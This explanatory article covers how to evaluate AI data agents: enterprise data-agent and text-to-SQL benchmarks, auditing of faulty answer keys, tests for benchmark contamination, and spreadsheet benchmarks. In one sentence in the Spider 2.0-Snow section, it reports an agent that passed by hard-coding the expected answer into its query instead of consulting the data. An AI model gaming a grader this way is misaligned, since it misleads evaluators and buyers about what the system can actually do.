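More recently, ClickHouse, a database company, took 201 questions from the traffic of its own internal analytics agent and ran 28 models on them. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% correctly. The questions are real requests from staff, but these staff already use an agent and have presumably learned which questions are worth asking it.

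For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) spent about two months interviewing six enterprises that were building data agents and analysing the answers. The enterprises were in technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, software services and healthcare. The researchers asked each one for the questions its users ask or wish they could ask, its schemas and join keys, and a plan of how an analyst would work out each answer by hand. One company, which sells project-management software, kept its data in two PostgreSQL databases, Salesforce, a MongoDB billing database and a searchable store of documents. One of its questions was "Which deals are 'at risk'?" The analyst's plan relied on the company's own definition, which covered deals due to close within 30 days with a probability below 50%, as well as accounts with billing problems or declining use.

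From the interviews the team drew four properties that it thought existing benchmarks had neglected:

- The answer requires data from several database systems, which may use different query languages.
- The systems write the same identifier differently, for example bid_123 in one and bref_123 in another.
- Some of the needed values sit inside free text, such as a ticket description.
- The question depends on specialist knowledge that the data doesn't reveal.

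The companies' data was private, so the team built its Data Agent Benchmark from public datasets and made them messier. It altered identifiers, used a language model to move values such as publication dates into free text, and spread each dataset over at least two database systems. The benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets. All of them require using more than one database, 84% require extracting values from free text, 73% require reconciling mismatched identifiers, and 62% require specialist knowledge.

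The working conditions are therefore more like those at the six companies than the questions are. One question asks for the sports article whose description has the most characters, which people are unlikely to need to know. Another, about city building projects, comes with its own definition of "accumulated total funding". The questions are this precise because, whenever reviewers disagreed about what one meant, the team reworded it until another member could reach the intended answer. That is good practice for a fair answer key, but it removes the ambiguity found in about half of the students' questions. The team also left out open-ended questions, such as why sales are falling, and requests that rely on live outside services, though it had found both to be common.

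The team tested three agents five times on each question. The one built on GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly on average, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 48%. No agent solved any question on the patents dataset, where dates appear in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019" and the agents' search patterns didn't cover them all. Incorrect plans and faulty code accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers, and choosing the wrong data for 11% (a wrong answer could involve more than one fault). These percentages are rough because a language model assigned the causes, and it agreed fully with a human reviewer on 20 of 30 cases.

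The 57% is an average of dataset averages, so each of the 2 questions about software packages counts 6.5 times as much as each of the 13 about customer relations. Agents can also score higher than this. The three tested were general-purpose products or a simple loop around a model, and Hex, which sells data agents, says recent attempts at the benchmark score around 85% or more.

### What the system may read

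A model's score on a data task also depends on what it can read besides the question. Two recent tests measured this by keeping the questions fixed and changing the context.

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 questions, mostly about treasury and finance, drawn from the logs of a single enterprise. Experts wrote the gold query for each question, recorded the business rules it relies on in short passages called evidence, and compiled longer documents of several thousand tokens that contain those rules among other material. By the team's count, 96% of the questions need knowledge that neither the question nor the schema supplies, such as how the company defines a metric or when its fiscal year begins.

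The team ran eight systems on the questions, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best on average. It answered 6.8% correctly when given only the question and the schema, 15.9% when the document was added, and 21.4% when the short evidence replaced the document. For a human comparison, the team had experts write queries for 212 of the questions under the same three conditions.

| Context supplied | Experts | Claude Code |
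|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| With the long document | 46.2% | 14.6% |
| With the short evidence | 84.0% | 20.3% |

With only the question and the schema, the experts failed on two thirds of the questions, so a score of 6% in that condition partly reflects the missing information. With the evidence, the experts got most of them right, but the agent still failed on four out of five, so missing context isn't its only problem. Wrong filters, such as a missing condition or the wrong code for a category, caused more than half of the failures of Qwen 3.6 Max, another of the eight.

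The gap is widest on the finance questions, which make up a third of the total. The eight systems averaged about 0.1% accuracy on them, even with the evidence. A faulty answer key can cause scores this close to zero, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. The experts made only 34 mistakes on the 212 questions. If those questions were a proportionate sample, about 70 were on finance, so the experts must have got at least half of the finance questions right.

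The other test, *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026), uses 107 questions that a company's staff had asked about its sales and marketing data, taken from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts. Sikaria's team ran the correct SQL on a frozen copy of the data and checked each result against the dashboard the business already trusted. They then ran an agent on the questions more than 150 times, varying the context between runs.

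One question was how much of the sales pipeline (the value of deals under way) a conference had influenced. An agent that had only the table definitions gave a figure 4.4 times too high. The marketing team knew three rules that the tables don't contain:

- Count each customer account once, however many of its people came.
- Count only deals that began after the event.
- Count only people who attended, leaving out those who merely registered.

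The agent had broken all three. With table definitions alone, it got 32% of the 107 questions right. Documentation, handwritten definitions and a formal map of the business's concepts raised this to at most 44%. Three set-ups that gave the agent SQL from the company's past work scored between 70% and 83%. The best supplied metric definitions that the team's software had extracted from analysts' old queries and checked against the data.

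Most of this gain came from questions that need a join. Accuracy on those 61 questions rose from 11% to 82% (about 43 more correct answers), while on the other 46 it rose from roughly 59% to 85% (about 12 more). Definitions given as SQL also worked better than the same logic in English, with 84% accuracy against 75%, and all of that difference came from the join questions. This fits the conference example, where much of the error came from counting the same deal once for every person who registered. An English sentence can warn against this double counting, but an old query shows which tables to link and where to remove the duplicates.

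Sikaria, who ran the test, has an author page on the blog of Atlan, which sells software for supplying context to AI agents. Atlan's site also carries material from the newsletter that published the results. In *Activate 2026*, Atlan tells customers that organisations with "context-aware systems" report 94 to 99% accuracy, against 10 to 31% for those without. Because a finding that context matters more than the model suits Atlan's business, the test should be repeated, but the finding shouldn't be dismissed for that reason. dbt Labs, which is in the same trade, has come to a similar view. It began its benchmark ADE-bench as a way to compare models, and now thinks the biggest gains are likely to come from more context.

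The 83% may also overstate how well the agent answers new questions. When a question comes from a dashboard or an analyst's inbox, somebody has usually already written SQL for it. If that query is still in the log from which the definitions come, the agent may be finding an old answer rather than working out a new one. That is still useful in an office where people keep asking the same things. Anyone repeating the test should remove the queries that answer the test questions from the log before extracting anything from it.

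Context made much less difference on the Data Agent Benchmark. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a description of the databases and a file of hints, and then took these away. GPT-5.5 scored 57% with both, 58% without the hints, and 55% without either. None of the three agents' scores changed by more than five points. The likely reason is that agents can get the knowledge these questions need without the added context. They can discover mismatched identifiers by looking at the data, and they have probably learned from public texts that stock volatility calls for prices adjusted for splits and dividends. But they can't have learned how one company decides that a deal is at risk. So when a benchmark is said to test domain knowledge, it is worth checking whether that knowledge is public.

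### Clarifying questions, refusals and hints

People who get a vague request from a colleague usually ask what the colleague means. Most text-to-SQL benchmarks don't let a system do this. Among those that Dörschner and colleagues reviewed, only CoSQL contains dialogues in which the system can ask for clarification. A hidden person played the system when these dialogues were recorded, and they include some requests that no query could satisfy. EntSQL doesn't allow for clarification. A benchmark that leaves it out favours systems that guess well and doesn't measure how well a system asks questions.

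A company can let the system ask clarifying questions in its own test with little extra work. Someone writes a note beside each test question saying what the person who asked it meant, for example that "growing" means more staff at the end of the year than at the start. When the system asks for clarification, a colleague or a second model answers from that note. The test should also record how many questions the system asks, since a system that questions every request would annoy its users. Offering users choices seems to help. Dörschner and colleagues report anecdotally that people generally can't repair an ambiguous question on their own, and they suggest multiple-choice options or proposed rewordings.

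Refusals need a rule as well. Sikaria's team counted a refusal as a miss, which is reasonable on questions that all have answers. But a wrong number was also just a miss, so the agent that overstated the conference's effect 4.4 times lost no more than it would have by admitting that it didn't know which deals to count. Most companies would prefer the admission. A simple way to reflect this is to subtract something for wrong answers:

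score = (right − c × wrong) / N

Here N is the number of questions and c is the number of right answers needed to make up for a wrong one. Suppose one system answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while a second gets 65 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 25. Plain accuracy puts the first ahead, 70% to 65%. With c = 1, the second leads, 55% to 40%. The value of c also determines when a system should answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering adds p − c(1 − p) on average and declining adds nothing, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 80% when c is 4. The value of c should be chosen before the test, based on how much harm a wrong figure would do in the report that uses it.

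A benchmark score means little unless the benchmark includes a few questions that have no answer, because otherwise a refusal can never be correct. The students' questions include useful examples, such as a request for a column that doesn't exist or for events in the last 14 days when the database records only the year.

Finally, the test may give the system information that it would never receive in use. The hints in the Data Agent Benchmark list which identifiers match despite their different formats, and which columns hold values needed for some answers. A user asking about book ratings wouldn't know this, although a well-kept data catalogue might contain it. In EntSQL, experts chose the short evidence for each question, so a system given that evidence doesn't have to find the right rule in a long document. BIRD's questions also come with short pieces of outside knowledge. For each item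 in the prompt, the evaluator should ask where it would come from in ordinary use. If it would come from searching the company's documents, the test should require the system to do that search. If nobody would supply it, the evaluator should remove it and run the test again.

Giving an agent more context can help or hurt. On one customer-relations question in the Data Agent Benchmark, an agent found the correct answer, read a hint about damaged identifiers that applied only to other questions, and changed its answer to a wrong one. Without the hints, it got that question right in two of five attempts. Ma and colleagues ran 4,680 trials to cover every combination of agent and context, at a total cost of $4,346, or about 93 cents a trial.

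## Auditing the answer key and prior exposure

Every score discussed so far depends on the gold answers being right, and errors in them can rank a worse system above a better one. When the answer key is public, developers may also have trained or adjusted their systems on the items that a buyer uses as a test. An evaluator can check for both problems, but it is much easier to show that a gold answer is wrong than to show prior exposure.

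### Auditing a sample of gold answers

The audit needs someone who knows SQL, someone who knows the subject and a copy of the benchmark's databases.

1. Draw about 100 items at random.
2. List what each gold query takes for granted, and test each assumption with a small query.
3. Have two experts judge every item separately.
4. Settle disagreements in discussion, consulting reference works when the dispute is about the subject and not the data.
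5. Classify each fault, and note whether fixing it changes the gold result.
6. Give each correction to someone who didn't write it.

If 20 of the 100 sampled items are faulty, then probably between 12% and 28% of the whole benchmark is faulty. That estimate is precise enough to show that a two-point lead on the leaderboard means little.

For the second step, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) provides a checklist. Its experts check how the query handles ties, duplicate rows and missing values, and whether it includes each condition in the question. They also confirm that the question's answer isn't empty.

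One item in BIRD's development set, the part that researchers use for their own testing, asks which driver in the French Grand Prix "has the slowest time in the 3rd lap". The gold query joins lap times to races, keeps the third laps of races with that name, and takes the top row after sorting:

```
ORDER BY time DESC LIMIT 1
```

This assumes that the times sort by length and that there is only one French Grand Prix. An auditor could test both assumptions like this:

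```
-- Are the times numbers or text?
SELECT DISTINCT typeof(time) FROM lapTimes;
-- Does 9:59 sort as slower than 11:00? (1 means yes)
SELECT '9:59.000' > '11:00.365';
-- How many races have this name?
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM races WHERE name = 'French Grand Prix';
```

The database stores the times as text and compares them character by character from the left, so a lap of 9:59 counts as slower than one of 11:00. The database also holds several races with this name, and the question doesn't specify a year. The question also doesn't make clear whether the answer should be the driver's name or ID number.

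On the benchmark's own data the faulty sort does no harm, so running the query would never have revealed the fault. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, repaired the item in three ways. They reworded the question to cover every year and ask for the ID, rewrote the sort, and added an invented driver with a third lap of 11:00.365, so that a query with the old sort would now fail. (A simpler sort was available, because the same table also holds each lap time in milliseconds.)

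Jin and Zhu's team sorted the faults it found in two benchmarks into four kinds:

| What is wrong | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | The question excludes the ends of a range, and the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the database | An event has several budget rows, and the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
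| The query or the supplied knowledge gets the subject wrong | The question concerns grades 1 to 12, and the query uses "K-12" enrolment, which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question has several reasonable readings | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Items with at least one fault | | 263 of 498 | 76 of 121 |

Misreading the database is the most common error in both benchmarks. A reviewer who reads only the question and the query will miss these errors, which the small test queries are meant to catch.

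### How much of the key is wrong

The table shows total error rates of 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the development set, and 62.8% for the published gold queries of Spider 2.0-Snow, the variant of Spider 2.0 that runs entirely on Snowflake. The team first had an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 run test queries against each item's database and write a report. Two of the four authors then separately judged each flagged item, and all four discussed the disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same faults in other items on the same databases and, for BIRD, added the 161 faulty items that a team called Arcwise had already found.

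On BIRD, the agent flagged 274 items, and the authors upheld 228 (83%). It missed 23 of Arcwise's 161. It cost $0.44 an item, or about $220 for the whole subset, so a company could afford the same first pass on a benchmark it relies on.

The count could be too low, because nobody reviewed every item the agent passed. It could also be too high, because the judges had built the agent themselves and read its argument before deciding. A company repeating the audit could have its experts judge a few dozen items before they see any report.

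A bigger reservation is that the 52.8% includes items with ambiguous questions, even when the gold query follows one sensible reading of the question. Zhu and Choi report that 26.5% of the gold queries changed in a version of Mini-Dev with corrected questions, supplied knowledge and queries, and 16.1% changed in a version with only the queries corrected. The share of items on which the benchmark would reject a sound answer is probably nearer to these figures than to 52.8%, though ambiguous questions can cause rejections too. But Jin and Zhu's team changed 41 gold queries when it corrected a separate random sample of 100 development items, so the true share is uncertain.

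The human score of 92.96% on BIRD's hidden test set is another reason for caution. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the mark for AI systems to beat. People could hardly have scored that well if half the gold results were wrong. Perhaps the hidden set is cleaner than the development set, or the people who took the test shared the habits of those who wrote the key. Many faults may also leave the result unchanged, as in the lap-time item.

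The 62.8% figure for Spider 2.0-Snow covers only the 121 of 547 items whose gold queries were public. The team used the 20 August 2025 versions of those queries. The benchmark's makers updated the gold queries that October, so the figure applies to an answer key that is no longer in use.

In an earlier correction, in July 2025, they reworded 71 of the 121 questions to remove ambiguity. This lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors into six items. One question asks for the percentage of motorcyclist deaths in collisions where riders wore no helmet. They reworded it to have systems divide deaths by collisions, which can give more than 100% if some collisions kill two people. Errors like this are why the sixth step of the audit, an independent check of each correction, is worth doing.

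### Scores and rankings after correction

To find out whether the errors affect comparisons, Jin and Zhu's team ran 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard on the random sample of 100 development items, before and after correction. It had corrected 48 of them. Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected items and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to 31%. These seven agents include the largest moves:

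| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64% | 81% | 6 | 1 |
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14 | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | 15 | 16 |

After correction, agents moved five places in the rankings on average, and none moved more than nine. Rankings on the 100 original items agreed well with rankings on the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85), so the sample was reasonably representative. Rankings before and after correction agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

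CHESS went from wrong to right on 26 items. On 12 of these, only the gold query had changed, so the old key had rejected answers that the new one accepts. In five of those 12, the old query lacked the keyword DISTINCT and so counted the same thing more than once. On the other 14, the team had also changed the question or the supplied knowledge, so part of the gain came from clearer instructions. SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, lost two points because it had left out DISTINCT in the same places as the annotators.

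The experiment shows that correcting a key can overturn a ranking, but it can't establish the correct order of these 16 agents. With 100 items, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and all 16 original scores lie within 17 points of each other. With 16 agents, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The corrected ranking also depends on what the auditors correct. When they repaired only the gold queries and not the questions, the ranking correlated at 0.59 with the fully corrected one. CHESS came first or tied for first in every corrected version, while Contextual-SQL, the original leader, ranged from 7th to 13th.

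A buyer could reasonably shortlist CHESS from this evidence, but Contextual-SQL's two-point lead was not a good reason to pick it. All 16 agents used models from 2025 or earlier, mostly GPT-4o and smaller ones, so their ranking is not a reliable guide to current systems.

### Good answers that fail and bad ones that pass

An audit can also begin with a system's failures. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google (2026) built verifiers that check whether a query fits a question without using the gold answer. One uses a language model to translate the query back into an ordinary question and compare its meaning with the original. Another generates a small database, works out the expected answer, and compares it with the query's result. Together these methods caught 64% of a leading system's errors. Using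 them on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, the researchers traced more than two thirds of the system's apparent failures to flawed labels in the benchmarks.

The share of failures caused by errors in the key depends on the system as well as on the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 items out of 100. A strong system that gets 5 of the other 90 wrong has 15 failures, two thirds of them due to the key. A weak system that gets 40 of the 90 wrong has 50 failures, a fifth of them due to the key. Errors in the key therefore distort comparisons most among the best systems, which buyers are most likely to be choosing between.

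Scoring programs also accept wrong queries that happen to return the gold result. Zhu and Choi put the average false positive rate of result matching at 32.8%. A stricter method is to search for a small database on which the system's query and the gold query give different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten systems on BIRD. Measured accuracy fell by between 11.3% and 14.2%, and the ranking changed.

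But some of those systems lost points they deserved. One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold query was meant to exclude both "-" and "+-", but its faulty condition excludes only "-". On the official data, it returns the same birth date as a correct query. The search looks for a database where the results differ, and on this question it found one for all ten systems. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that when a system's query and the gold query disagree, the gold query is often the wrong one. An evaluator who wants stricter scoring should therefore audit the key first. A tool such as *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) can then generate databases containing duplicates and missing values, and it works on private benchmarks too.

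Many questions also have several right answers, such as those that don't specify which columns to return. Yet most scoring programs allow only one gold query per question, as Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*. Programs also treat row order, extra columns and empty results differently, so they can give the same queries different scores. The toolkit accepts several gold queries per question, and an evaluator can use it to score answers to a company's own questions.

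Spider 2.0 also came to accept several answers per task. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each task had a single gold query at first. As teams submitted results, the maintainers discovered that many tasks allow several valid queries with different results, and they kept updating the scoring. *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, by the company Emergence AI, counts 1,544 accepted result files for the 547 Snowflake questions, nearly three each. The updates make the scoring fairer, but scores from different months are not based on the same key.

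### Testing for prior exposure

Benchmark files are usually on public websites where AI developers collect training text, so a language model may have been trained on the questions and gold queries before anyone tests it. Developers can also deliberately fine-tune a model on the published answers. Exposure is less visible when they try many versions of a prompt or an agent, score each against the public key, and keep the best. This doesn't train the model, but it fits the prompt or agent to the benchmark's particular questions and errors, so the final score overstates how well the system would do on new questions.

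Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for signs of prior exposure in the system's behaviour. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question, ranked these by how far the sentence structure departed from the original, and ran six models on them. A model that understands the question should do about equally well on all ten, so a drop in performance as the paraphrases move further from the published wording suggests that the model remembers that wording.

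On Spider, published in 2018, every model lost at least 10 points of accuracy on the most distant paraphrases, but accuracy hardly changed on BIRD, published in 2023. Safarzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models have seen more of the older benchmark.

The evidence is suggestive, but paraphrases can change a question's meaning. In a check on 100 Spider questions, people judged a little over 85% of the paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so up to 15% may have asked for something else, which is about the size of the drop. However, they found no more changes of meaning among distant paraphrases than among close ones, so it is hard to explain the steady decline by changes of meaning. The stable scores on BIRD don't rule out prior exposure either, because all six models came out after BIRD did, and a model could recall a gold query from a reworded question.

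Other tests look for different traces:

- Give the system new questions of the same kind. Safarzadeh and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 did much worse on Termite, a dataset it had presumably never seen, than on Spider. New questions may simply be harder, so a second system with a known history makes a useful comparison.
- Check whether the model finds the benchmark's items more probable in their published order than in a shuffled one. Nothing but exposure to the file would explain a preference for the published order.
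- Run the system on a copy of the database with meaningless table and column names, as in the test described earlier. A drop doesn't by itself prove memory.
- Look at items with known faults in the key. A system that reproduces an arbitrary mistake, such as a missing filter that the question clearly asks for, has probably learned it from the key or from training data by the same annotators.

The last test requires auditing the answer key first, but little extra work after that. A single matching mistake is weak evidence of prior exposure, because people and models make some of the same mistakes independently, and forgetting DISTINCT is one of the most common.

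### The rise of Spider 2.0-Snow scores

Spider 2.0-Snow is a good case for these tests because its scores rose fast and its answers were public for most of that time. In December 2024, Lei and colleagues released all the gold results and a small share of the gold queries so teams could score themselves. Two weeks later, they asked developers not to fine-tune models on the gold queries. GPT-4o scored 12.98% with Spider-Agent, the makers' own simple agent. By May 2026, the top entry, Native mini, had reached 90.31%.

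Better models explain part of the rise. With the same simple agent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.78% and Qwen3-Coder 31.08%, about two to two and a half times GPT-4o's score. Changing the agent around a fixed model made a larger difference:

| Model | With Spider-Agent | With a later agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55% | 63.80% (DSR-SQL) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78% | 61.43% (WindAgent) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78% | 38.03% (ReFoRCE) |
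| o1-preview | 23.58% | 31.26% (ReFoRCE) |

An improved agent can find the right tables among hundreds of columns and test and repair its queries, which would also help on a company's database. But the developers could also check each change against the public results, so the table of scores doesn't show how much of the improvement is general skill and how much is adjustment to these 547 questions.

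Liu and colleagues provide some evidence from newer questions. They used an AI agent to rewrite Spider 2.0-Snow tasks so that each one needs a language-model function inside the SQL, for example to classify reviews by complaint. On the resulting 465 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 with Spider-Agent scored 70.3%, and two other leading models scored 69.0% and 67.1%. These scores come from the same simple agent and from tasks with new gold queries, so recent models do have much more skill than GPT-4o did. The comparison is imperfect because the rewriting also made the questions more explicit, and the databases and original questions had been public for over a year.

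In the same experiment, three more elaborate text-to-SQL agents did no better than the simple one when all four used the same model. Liu and colleagues think this is because the rewritten tasks depend less on finding the right tables, which is what the elaborate agents specialize in. A 2026 model may also need less help, or part of these agents' advantage on the original questions may have come from tuning to those questions.

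Changes to the key also raised some scores. In the October 2025 update, Lei and colleagues fixed the scoring and updated the affected leaderboard entries. Accepting more results as correct can raise a system's score but can't lower it. Nobody has published scores for the best agents of early 2025 under the present key, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from these changes.

The top scores are hard to reconcile with the errors in the old answer key. In seven of the audited questions, the gold query strips quotation marks from the output although the question never mentions it, and Jin and Zhu report that a system had to do the same to pass. A developer comparing outputs with the public results would notice this immediately, but a system seeing the question for the first time would have no reason to strip the marks. If the benchmark's makers have since fixed those items, exposure to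 the public results isn't needed to explain the high scores.

Emergence AI examined 32 mismatches between its own results on this benchmark and the accepted ones. It attributed 20 to data that had changed since the makers recorded the answers, 5 to differences between BigQuery and Snowflake, 3 to databases that were no longer available, and only 4 to its own system. As a vendor, Emergence AI has an interest in that conclusion, but the causes it lists are specific enough for others to check. If no system can get the other 28 items right, the highest honest score is about 95%, and Native mini's 90.31% is already close to that. Emergence AI also warns that the scoring compares only results, so an agent can pass by writing the expected answer into its query without consulting the data, and it found one such case.

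The public record therefore supports a large real improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the last 20 or 30 points would carry over to new questions. An evaluator could find out by writing 50 new questions for the same databases, auditing the gold answers and keeping them private, and then testing a leading agent and a simple one that use the same model. If the leading agent scores 90% on the public questions and 60% on the new ones, the gap is about four times the standard error of the new score. If the simple agent's score drops as much, the new questions are probably harder. If the simple agent's score holds steady, tuning to the public key becomes the more likely explanation.

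## Testing on working spreadsheets

Much of the data work that people give AI systems is in spreadsheets rather than databases. A spreadsheet has no schema, and its author can put a title, two tables, a total and a note to a colleague on one sheet without recording what the layout means. Comparing row and column counts, as one would for a database, misses most of what makes a spreadsheet difficult to work with.

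### The same data, tidy and in use

A test table might hold four sales figures like this:

| region | month | sales_eur | provisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2026-01 | 12000 | no |
| North | 2026-02 | 15000 | no |
| South | 2026-01 | 8000 | no |
| South | 2026-02 | 9000 | yes |

In the workbook of the person who looks after them, the same figures might look like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
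| 1 | Sales, €k | 2026 (merged across B to D) | | |
| 2 | | Jan | Feb | Total |
| 3 | North | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| 4 | South | 8 | 9 (yellow fill) | 17 |
| 5 | Total | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 6 | | | | |
| 7 | Target | Jan | Feb | |
| 8 | North | 11 | 14 | |
| 9 | South | 9 | 9 | |

A system can find February's sales in the tidy table by filtering on the month and adding two numbers. On the working sheet, a program that adds up column C gets 71, because the column also contains a total and two sales targets. The correct figure is 24 thousand euros, but the unit appears only in cell A1.

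Other facts are harder to see. Cell C4 displays 9 but contains the formula `=10*Rates!B2`, which converts a sale of 10,000 dollars at a rate of 0.9 kept on another sheet, so South's February figure will change whenever somebody updates the rate. A program reading the merged header finds "2026" in B1 and nothing in C1 or D1. The yellow fill means the figure is provisional, but the author never wrote that convention down.

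Real files have the same traits. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pricing sheet with a column headed "IF NGPL MidContinent index (@ Baker)". The header suggests a daily exposure figure, but the formula calculates a payment timing of 55 days. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) includes a rent workbook where a filter hides one of the tenancies that a correct answer must list, and an equipment register where a cabinet's label appears only in a diagram pasted onto the sheet. The paper counts 13 structural and formatting features in its 58 workbooks, with a median of four per workbook. In 21 of its 70 tasks, the answer depends on layout or on features like these.

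A company can make a similar count on the fifty workbooks its staff use most, using a short script to find merged cells, comments, hidden rows, coloured cells, pictures and cross-sheet formulas. If a third of the workbooks have hidden rows and none of the benchmark's do, the benchmark score doesn't measure how well a system handles them.

### Where the files and requests come from

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *SpreadsheetBench* to replace the invented sheets of earlier benchmarks. In their slides, they criticised those benchmarks for having one regular table, a short instruction and a single test case. They took 912 questions from Excel forums and paired each with about three versions of a spreadsheet that had similar structure but different data, for a total of 2,729 versions.

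The questions are real, but people post them on a forum when they are stuck on one step, and they probably cut the file down before showing it to strangers. The files average about 1.4 sheets, and the median solution has only about 100 cells.

SpreadsheetBench has little room left to measure improvement. Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025), which the spreadsheet-agent company released with the benchmark's original researchers, reported a best result of 68.9%, up from 20% a year earlier, and introduced a subset of 400 tasks that people had checked. By July 2026, GRID's agent had scored 91.25% on that subset, according to Sigurðarson's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (2026), and GPT for Work reported 92.5% in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. GPT for Work also proposed 21 corrections to the benchmark, and the maintainers accepted four.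 When it re-ran the 11 tasks it considered genuine failures, its agent solved 7 of them more than half the time. At this level, chance and disputed answers can decide the order of the top systems.

Spreadsheets from the open web are plentiful, but few of them calculate anything. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Future*, checked two well-known collections for the features they wanted to test. One, FUSE, gathers files from across the internet. The other contains internal files that became public after the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

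| Feature | FUSE | Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 4.6% | 58.1% |
| Charts | 0.5% | 10.6% |
| Conditional formatting (rules that colour cells by value) | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Pivot tables (summaries that group and total data) | 0.04% | 1.6% |

Files on open-data portals are probably closer to those in FUSE, because governments publish them for the public to read or download. They are reasonable for testing whether a system can find a figure under a complicated header, but poor for testing whether it can repair a budget.

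Company spreadsheets are the best match for company work, but they are hard to get. Researchers have relied heavily on Enron's, which come from one firm, date mostly from around 2000, and have been public long enough for AI developers to have trained on them. Of the tasks that Uniyal and colleagues built from Enron and FUSE, a third concern utilities and another 13% concern mining, oil and gas.

### Four benchmarks built on larger workbooks

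Finch has 172 finance and accounting workflows, which Dong and colleagues built in three ways. They used a language model to search Enron's emails for messages that stated a business goal and had a spreadsheet attached. They compared successive versions of the same workbook and inferred what the analyst had done between them. They also wrote tasks around finished spreadsheets and reports from investment firms, governments and the World Bank. Ideally, an email thread had both the "before" and "after" files attached, but few did, so experts often had to reconstruct a missing file.

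The median workflow covers 15,000 cells. In one task, the agent must check a summary of staff numbers for 39 departments against the departments' own sheets, whose layouts vary slightly. In human grading, GPT 5.1 Pro, a leading system of late 2025, passed 38.4% of workflows. It passed 48.6% of those with a single task and 5.6% (1 of 18) of those with four or more.

For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 finance professionals spent over 1,500 hours on 321 tasks. They built complete workbooks from company filings and other public data, then removed parts or planted errors. Two reviewers who had not written the task solved it using only the instruction and the input file, and the team compared their work with the answer. About 80 of the 400 candidate tasks failed this process.

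SpreadsheetBench 2's workbooks average 11.8 sheets, but its instructions average 429 words because the team required each task to have a single correct solution. When Garre and colleagues asked professionals to write requests as they would to a colleague, the median length was 55.5 words. Part of the benchmark is also less realistic than the rest. The project's website classes 97 samples as synthetic, the same number as the template-filling tasks, which average 1.2 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6 led the March 2026 leaderboard with 34.9%, but would score about 27% without the template tasks. It solved 12 of 100 debugging tasks, in which the agent has to find planted errors without knowing where they are.

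*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can build a financial model from scratch. Its cases come from two modelling competitions and a training course. In one case, the agent receives a document describing the purchase of a fictional company, with assumptions such as 6.5% interest for ten years. It must produce linked profit, balance-sheet and cash-flow statements and calculate the return on the investment. The starting material is cleaner than in an office, where an analyst usually inherits someone else's workbook.

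The results are more recent. Agents built on Claude Fable 5 lead, followed closely by those built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score was 92.4 out of 100 on cases that need no deep financial knowledge, and 72.6 on cases that recent graduates could not do without help. These are weighted rubric scores, not the percentage of workbooks that were fit to use.

GDP.xlsx covers 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and law. The agent has up to an hour, and only its written answer about the workbook is graded. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon met every criterion in 38.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 30.3%, while the median across 20 model configurations was 19.3%. Each task author started from a workflow in which AI models had failed them. This selection makes the benchmark useful for comparing strong systems, but the scores probably understate how often those systems succeed on everyday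 requests.

| Benchmark | Files | What counts as success | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | Enron, other financial files, public reports | A person accepts the whole workflow | 38.4%, GPT 5.1 Pro |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Expert-built, mostly from filings | Every cell matches; checklist for charts | 34.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
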